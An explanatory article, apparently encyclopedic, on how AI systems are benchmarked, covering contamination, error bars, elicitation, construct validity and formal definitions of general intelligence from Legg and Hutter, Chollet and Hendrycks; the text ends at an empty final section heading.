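# General AI capability, task performance and benchmark contamination

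## How AI systems are tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Technology chief executives also cite their company's score on one benchmark, MMLU, in presentations to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt wrote in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Most of the systems tested are now large language models, which are programs that learn from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions, write software or work through a task on a computer.

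### From one item to a leaderboard

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, reproduces one of them. The question is what GDP per capita was in the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and the options are about $300, about $3,000, about $8,000 and about $15,000. (Lambert's verdict on the item is "Internet trivia more than intelligence", though the lecture adds that it tracked the knowledge a model had picked up in training quite well.)

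A tester gives the item to a model inside a prompt, the text that the model receives. In the prompt for the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team asked the model to reason concisely and end with a set sentence containing the letter of the answer. A short program then searches the reply for that letter and gives 1 point if it matches the answer key and 0 if not. This method is crude, because a model can produce the right answer and still score 0 for wording the last line differently. Lambert cites formatting mismatches that cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

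SWE-bench Verified is scored by running tests on code rather than by matching an answer letter. Each of its 500 items is a real fault report or request from one of 12 open-source software projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, the model gets access to the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to produce a fix. Epoch AI explains that the fix counts if it passes the tests that the human developer's fix had to pass.

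The benchmark score is then just an average. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and there are $n$ items,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

A score of 92% on MMLU means that about 12,900 of the model's roughly 14,000 answers matched the answer key. The number of questions affects how much a score varies by chance. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has only 198. If a model's true success rate on questions of that kind is 77%, the selection of questions will typically move its score by about 3 points in either direction. With as many questions as MMLU has, the score would typically move by about a third of a point. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and settings, a spread the testers could not distinguish from noise.

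A leaderboard ranks systems by score. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept an early one on his personal website for MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for a neural network system.

### Training data, test data and the shared task

MNIST is usually split into 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Developers may use the training images however they like, but the ranking depends only on the test images. The split is needed because a program that simply stored all the training images with their labels would make no errors on those images but could not classify new ones.

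Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the split buys in statistical terms. The quantity of interest is the expected error of a model $f$,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(X), Y\right)\right],$$

where $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its correct label and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's output is. This is the average error over all the items that the same source could ever produce. Nobody can observe it, but the average error on the test set is a sound estimate of it under three conditions: the test items are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Even when all of that holds, the estimate concerns more items *from the same population*. It does not cover digits on weathered street signs.

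Bill Highleyman described many of the principles of testing on shared data in a 1959 thesis on character recognition, and mailed the dataset to other researchers. Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, adopted shared tests in the 1960s, but most of AI did not. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave a few elite laboratories large grants with hardly any conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history quoted in the paper, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during presentations. Laboratories demonstrated programs that solved toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and nobody could tell whether one approach was ahead of another. As late as December 1988, organisers of a *Workshop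 on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* complained that the field had little agreement on training and test sets, and that groups which did measure their systems could often compare them only with their own past results.

This changed in speech recognition. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, needed a way to fund AI work when agencies had stopped trusting promises about AI. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes how Wayne had the US standards agency, now NIST, build common speech datasets and graded projects by their results on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, came out as a prototype on CD-ROM in the same month as the workshop, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already split into training and test sets. In this shared-task method, which the literature usually calls the common task framework, an organiser fixes one task, gives every team the same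 training data, and scores every system on the same held-out data by the same rule.

Accounts differ on how early tests affected AI funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed the most advanced AI doing no better than "dumb" statistical methods, and helped cause a long slump in funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne's emphasis on evaluation with restarting funding. Both accounts can be true if the tests discredited one approach to AI and gave sponsors a reason to fund its rival. Church and Hestness also recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

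Laboratories need to compare systems on the same test data because test sets collected by the same procedure can still produce different scores. *Datasets* describes an experiment by Recht and three colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field. If each laboratory had gathered its own images, differences between the test sets would have hidden the differences between the systems. But the models kept nearly the same order on the new sets as on the old. Hardt concludes from this and similar results that benchmarks have been reliable for their rankings rather than their scores. Even before language models, then, it was hard to infer a system's ability from its percentage score.

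### What language models changed

Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep test data locked away and use it only once, but machine learning researchers put theirs online, where anyone could download it and test against it thousands of times. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In image recognition, this repeated testing seems to have done surprisingly little harm, although one would expect it to lead developers to fit their models to the test. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, the models that scored highest on the old test also scored highest on the new one.

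ImageNet competitors started from a known training set, but language models are trained on text gathered across the web. An outsider has no way to find out whether that text included the test items, discussions of them, or thousands of similar exercises. The old split between training and test data was designed to keep the test items independent of the model, and outsiders now have to take that independence on trust. The obvious worry is contamination, meaning answer-relevant information that reaches a system by a route other than the ability being tested. Hardt has a broader worry, which is that two models may differ in how much exam-like material they saw even if neither saw the exam, so the worse model may score higher because it had more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that this kind of preparation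 is not malpractice. It does upset rankings, though, which used to be the reliable part of benchmarking. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when they target similar skills, and proposes giving every model the same test-specific training before comparing them.

Another change is that the same model is now tested on many different tasks. The best model on MNIST's handwritten digits was not expected to translate French, but a language model can attempt both, as well as a law exam. Organisers therefore combine many tasks into one overall ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task casts a vote and losing candidates can change the winner. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tests. Model A beats B on the first two and loses to B on the third, so A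 leads. Then two weak models enter, ranking below both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third. A's ranks go from 1, 1, 2 to 1, 1, 4, while B's stay at 2, 2, 1, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

Finally, developers often report their own models' scores. Epoch AI found that developers' figures on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs, so outright misreporting does not seem to be the main problem, at least on simple tests. But outsiders do not know how a model was tuned before it was tested. Lambert describes laboratories that tune their models against 50 or more benchmarks during development, then publish results on a public selection without disclosing which tests they had kept aside and which they had practised on. A developer may also supply the test itself. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard figure in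 model releases. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended another in its place.

### Elicitation and saturation

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that a tester uses to draw out a system's performance. It can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Lambert's most extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of interactive environments. In one of them, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a hand-crafted harness, which is software that feeds the model its prompts, gives it tools and manages what information stays available to it. The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that solves a problem in 30% of independent tries will solve it at least once in ten tries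 with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, and a headline may report either figure.

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. MNIST was saturated long ago, and the best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000 images. The ceiling is often lower than 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, included a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth. Its official answer was "oganesson", which chemists expect to be a solid. Lambert puts the usual ceiling at 90 to 95%, so a model that scores 92% may already have reached it.

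### One score, two readings

When a model scores 92% on a benchmark of reasoning problems, a reader may conclude narrowly that it solved 92% of those problems, or broadly that it can reason. The narrow conclusion describes a past result, which anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and answer key can check, give or take some noise. The broad conclusion also covers problems that nobody has written yet, in forms the benchmark did not include.

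Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the field took a method for comparing systems on specific tasks and, without justification, began treating it as a measure of general ability. They argue that any benchmark is specific, finite and bound to its context. But hardly anyone cares about 198 particular science questions for their own sake, and Burnham argues in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that a good benchmark should address more than whether AI can do one specific task. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a new problem needs the score to reflect at least some ability beyond the questions tested. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports such a broader interpretation. The score alone can't establish this, because a model could reach 92% either by working through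 unfamiliar problems or by having seen most of the questions, or close variants of them, during training.

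## What a task score shows and what a capability claim adds

### The narrow claim

Task performance, in the strict sense, is an expected score. It is the average a system would get over a stated set of tasks if a tester could run all of them under stated conditions. If $T$ is the source of the items, $c$ the conditions (prompt, tools, number of attempts) and $s(x, c)$ the score on item $x$, then

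$$\text{performance}(T, c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[s(x, c)\right].$$

As with expected error, a benchmark score only estimates this quantity. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller treats the items as random draws from an infinite "super-population" of questions and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. Suppose a model answers 460 of 500 questions correctly (92%). The standard error is $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 500}$, or about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, either way, so the interval for the model's success rate on further questions from the same source is 89.6% to 94.4%.

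Even for this limited purpose, the interval may be too narrow. If the 500 questions consist of five questions on each of 100 passages, a model that misreads one passage may lose all five points. If the five answers on a passage were always all right or all wrong, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the interval would be about ±5.3 points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for such dependence were sometimes more than three times the usual ones. *evalci* also re-analyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

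More questions would narrow the interval, to about ±0.24 points with 50,000, but it would still apply only to the kinds of task tested. If all the questions are short logic puzzles, increasing their number from 500 to 50,000 would not show how well the model spots a flaw in a contract.

### Capability as a disposition

A capability claim is about a property the model has whether or not anyone is testing it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The paper *Capabilities* (2024) classifies most capabilities as dispositions because their basis is in the person or thing that has them. A student who learns to program in C++ has gained a capability, and losing it would take some physical change in her brain. An officer's authority to issue orders is different because it comes from outside the officer. A *general* capability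 is a disposition that covers many kinds of task, including ones no one has tested.

A test can change the disposition it is meant to detect, so a disposition can't be defined simply by what would happen in the test. The simple analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis stated and *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes, defines it that way. It says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response on undergoing the stimulus. But suppose a device attached to a dead wire makes it conduct as soon as someone connects a battery. Current would flow in the test, although the wire had no disposition to conduct beforehand. If the device instead cut off a live wire on contact, no current would flow, although the wire was disposed to conduct before the test.

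In AI testing, a bad prompt can suppress an ability that the model has, and the software around a model can supply an ability that the test then appears to reveal in the model. The harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one ARC-AGI-3 environment may have supplied an ability in this way. According to *Capabilities*, the fences, gates and armed guards at the Rafah border crossing together have the capability to allow or prevent passage. By the same reasoning, the 97.1% belongs to the model and the harness together, so anyone who deploys the model without the harness should not expect it.

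### From the score to the ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose conditions for a sound error estimate came up earlier, describe every larger conclusion from a benchmark as a measurement plus assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$: the measurement $M$ and the assumptions $A$ together imply the inference $I$, and $M$ alone does not. For the model with 92% on a set of reasoning problems, the full argument might run:

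1. The model's success rate on problems from this source is about 92%.
2. These problems represent reasoning, rather than some convenient corner of it.
3. Nothing other than reasoning produced the score.
4. The result carries over to other problems, wordings and settings.
5. So the model can reason.

Testing provides evidence only for the first premise. Each of the other premises needs its own evidence and can be false even if the 92% score is accurate.

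A test's questions may not represent the capability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a test that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The choice of categories can also distort image tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that 120 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge are dog breeds. The organisers wanted the test to include fine distinctions, but a program that is good at telling dog breeds apart therefore gets more credit than it would for recognising objects in general.

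A score can also reflect something other than the ability being tested. Raji and colleagues cite experiments on question-answering benchmarks in which researchers shuffled the words of a question until it made no sense, and models still gave the right answer by matching surface patterns. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the psychometric term construct-irrelevant variance for score differences caused by formatting quirks, oddities in the answer key or leaked answers. An average hides all of these, but results for individual items can expose some of them. If models that do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to fail an item, the item is probably flawed.

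An answer often depends on several abilities, so the evidence may not show which one is missing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers under different statistical assumptions. Under one set of assumptions, poor results on movie recommendation counted as weak social reasoning. When the analysis also allowed for gaps in world knowledge, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly.

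The assumption that results carry over runs into a peculiarity of language models. In human testing, it is fairly reasonable to treat the effects of wording and circumstance as random noise that averages out. Jo and Wilson argue that with AI systems these effects are systematic, and write the score on item $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability the tester wants to measure, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the question's phrasing, $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, $g(c)$ is the effect of context such as earlier conversation, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Benchmark writers usually give each question one phrasing, so the score combines $\theta_i$ and $s(x_i)$, and adding more questions in the same style does not separate them. Testers can help by phrasing each question in several ways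 and averaging the results, but they must then assume that their phrasings resemble the ones real users would choose.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this inference with people long before it arose with language models. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence should support a test before it is published. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, developed the committee's main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Construct validity becomes the issue when no outside standard fully captures the attribute. A multiple-choice spelling test can be checked against dictation, but a test of anxiety has no comparable standard.

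Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the evidence with an imagined test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what the test measures. Once someone claims that test X measures *proneness to anxiety*, rival explanations matter, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined findings. Scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern well, but ambition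 does not.

The general method places the construct in a nomological network, a set of stated laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. If the network's predictions repeatedly fail, that counts against the test or the theory. Validity in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, at least 36% of the variation is tentatively relevant. The test's validity then lies between 36% and 84%, and further studies can narrow the range. Benchmark papers almost never attempt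 such an estimate.

Researchers now distinguish several forms of evidence. A test has *content validity* if its items cover the whole construct. To show this for the reasoning benchmark, somebody would have to list the kinds of reasoning that count and sample from each. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they don't track scores on tests of unrelated abilities. A reasoning score that rises and falls with trivia scores may measure recall.

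*Predictive validity* depends on whether scores predict a later result that people care about. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something the employer does value. For AI, the obvious result to predict is performance after deployment, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out. *Ecological validity* depends on how closely the test resembles the setting where people will use the system. A model that diagnoses patients well from a tidy paragraph of symptoms may do badly when it has to get the symptoms from a rambling conversation. A test can have one kind of validity without the other, as the employer's block test has good predictive validity but almost no ecological validity.

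Cronbach and Meehl add that people can validate a test publicly only if they share roughly the same theory of the construct. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks on others and a colleague includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the colleague that a test is valid may convince the first psychologist that it is no good. Much the same happens when two AI laboratories mean different things by "reasoning".

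### Can a finite benchmark stand for everything?

Raji and colleagues criticise "general" benchmarks by comparing them to a museum in a 1974 children's book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, in rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but when Grover from *Sesame Street* opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" similarly put a universal label on a finite set of tasks that somebody chose from a particular point of view. An earlier version of the paper argued that enlarging a closed problem does not make it an open one, so adding more tasks would not make a benchmark general.

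GLUE is a set of tasks that its creators presented as a general evaluation of language understanding. They collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and how much room for improvement remained. All of the tasks are in English, and none systematically covers pragmatics, which includes how a listener understands "it's cold in here" as a request to shut the window. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". ImageNet's creators described their collection as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Among images in the 2011 version with an identifiable country of origin, 45% came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

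Raji and colleagues are right that no dataset can establish a general capability by itself, but the finite size of datasets seems a weaker reason for this than the fact that they aren't random samples. Pollsters can describe a whole country after talking to a thousand people because they know who belongs to the population and can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. A dataset may still be one useful piece of evidence for a general capability. Psychologists have no complete list of anxious behaviour either, and they still test for anxiety by checking scores against a network of other evidence. Raji and colleagues advise keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-described tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as systematic suites of test cases and close analysis of errors.

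### What benchmark papers provide

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark creators supply the missing premises. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

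Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the papers therefore gave a widely agreed definition.

The interval of ±2.4 points assumes that the items are random draws, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was easy to get, and a further 27.0% used it in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, fewer than a third compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

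These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experts presumably differ on whether a definition is "contested". The review also omits benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. Still, the gaps are too large to be explained by disagreement between reviewers, particularly on statistics, where a paper either reports an uncertainty estimate or does not. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) also lists construct validity among the field's systemic flaws. It reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, so it shows how widespread the complaint is but doesn't measure how many benchmarks have the flaw.

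Bean and colleagues' verdict on GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, depends on what the score is used to claim. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. Its creators also called it useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and said that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. The benchmark does not measure the two separately, so a rise in the score could come from better reading.

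### When a low score misleads

It is no safer to infer from a low score that a system lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A system can have a capability and still fail to show it. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if pupils often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score no longer means that they are bad at mathematics.

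Output format is a common reason that language models score below their ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review required answers in a structured form such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that a model which is bad at producing JSON could look incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Testers can check for this by measuring the formatting skill separately or by allowing retries. The test items may also be wrong, as with the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI found rejecting correct fixes. And a single attempt can miss what a model does only occasionally. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that the model could do the tasks, but that its highest-scoring answers were ones it was unlikely to give.

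If a model solves a task once without leaked answers or a lucky guess, that refutes the claim that it cannot do the task. Repeated failures under one prompt don't prove the claim, because another prompt might work. But if a defender can always blame the prompt, capability claims become impossible to refute. A claim becomes testable when it states its conditions, as in "solves these problems in one attempt with a plain prompt" or "solves them at least once in a hundred attempts with expert prompting." A customer and a safety evaluator may reasonably care about different conditions.

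### The defence from rankings

Many engineers would find most of this irrelevant. They use benchmarks to decide which of two methods to pursue, and for that a score only needs to rank the methods correctly. In Jo and Wilson's fair account of this view, simple averages are quick to compute and easy to communicate, and some vagueness about what they measure is acceptable as long as they track results elsewhere.

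In image recognition, the evidence supports the engineers. Between 2010 and 2015 the reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and the gains extended beyond ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study of 16 ImageNet models whose ranking stayed almost the same on other image-classification tasks. In another study, researchers trained six learning algorithms that had brought advances on ImageNet from scratch on a different image collection, and saw similar gains. Absolute accuracy did not transfer in this way, and dropped sharply with even small changes to the images. On the rebuilt test sets, too, the models kept their order while their scores fell. Even Raji and colleagues concede that large benchmarks predict results on other benchmarks well, which they attribute to overlap in the datasets' contents.

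This defence was tested on image models trained on the same data, and it is strongest there. Language models are trained on different data, and their rankings on tests of similar skills often conflict. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff has pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%.

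A weather model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that it can forecast storms well. GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading operational forecasting system on several key measures of the WeatherBench benchmark. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it also tends to produce overly smooth forecasts at longer range, because blurring the prediction is a good hedge under the standard scoring rules. Those rules often penalise errors too lightly on rare, high-impact events such as storms. A grid operator preparing for storms would still need to test GraphCast on storms.

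## Definitions of general capability and tests built on them

Testing general capability, rather than skill at one task, requires deciding which tasks to include and how to weight them. Four groups of researchers have made these choices in very different ways, and the same system can look strong under one approach and weak under another.

### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, the widest range they thought reasonable.

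The agent and the environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one toy case, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and earns a dollar if it is right. Chess fits the same frame, with a reward for winning. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

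Here $\pi$ is the agent, represented as a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine (roughly, in a chosen programming language). Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has weight 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has weight of about one millionth.

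There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects simplicity as a reason for weighting them this way.

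The formula accounts for breadth of ability, which a single benchmark score misses. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess carries little weight in the formula and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that program would make some progress in almost every environment.

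Nobody can calculate the score, because that requires knowing the shortest program for each environment. Someone who has found a 50-bit program still has to rule out every shorter one, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

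Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, ran each one as an environment, threw out any that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn, and averaged the agent's rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling already applies the weights. A language built around lists, like Lisp, would make environments made of lists more common, and one built around logical rules, like Prolog, would produce more logical puzzles.

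Changing the language, or reference machine, changes every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but even 10 bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change how agents rank, and expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be very large. A permissible weighting can give 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where pressing one button first brings full reward for ever and pressing any other brings nothing. Every agent that presses the right button then scores above 0.999 and every other agent below 0.001, however well either does elsewhere. By a similar construction, Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some weighting brings its score as close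 to the maximum as you like.

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these contrived weightings unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggest that even with a reasonable machine, people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for processing what the senses deliver. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related criticism that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, when almost all environments are complex.

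### Skill and what it cost to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a universal scale of intelligence, arguing that even human intelligence is not universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to name the tasks it covers, and that these should be tasks that matter to people.

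Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a given scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised. He treats skill as the output of intelligence. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent.

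A developer can therefore produce a high skill score without general capability. One way is to build in the solution. In the 1960s, Evans worked out how to solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests and coded his method into a program called ANALOGY, which then solved them. The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations, the table would play superbly but still be useless at anything unlike them. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

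A quick learner and a slow one with a vast amount of practice can get the same score, and Chollet wants a measure that separates them. Suppose a surgeon with thirty years' experience is slow to learn new procedures, while a trainee starting from the same basic knowledge learns them in a week. By Chollet's definition, the trainee is more intelligent, though most patients would prefer the surgeon. Chollet presents the definition as useful for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it.

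The definition is also hard to apply to commercial language models, because it requires a measure of a model's experience and outsiders don't know what the model was trained on.

### The profile of an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from people instead. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points:

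| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition divides each ability into narrower ones. Of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, 4 are for induction (working out a hidden rule), 2 each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. The definition provides task descriptions with sample questions rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark,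 but it also means two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing long-term memories, which means it would retain nothing it learned from one conversation to the next. They compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, not just the total. Developers can partly hide such a gap by putting a whole project into the model's prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this stops working for tasks that take weeks.

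The total also depends on weights that nobody can derive from theory. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging because a severe deficit in one human faculty usually impairs the whole person, and it compares models under stricter kinds of average. Under a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, both models would score zero because a single zero makes the total zero.

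Chollet had argued against this approach in 2019, saying that reading, writing and other abilities people acquire through experience are hard to distinguish from skills. Counting such abilities raises GPT-5's score considerably. The model earned 29 of 30 points on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of 70 on the other seven abilities.

### Rating the tasks

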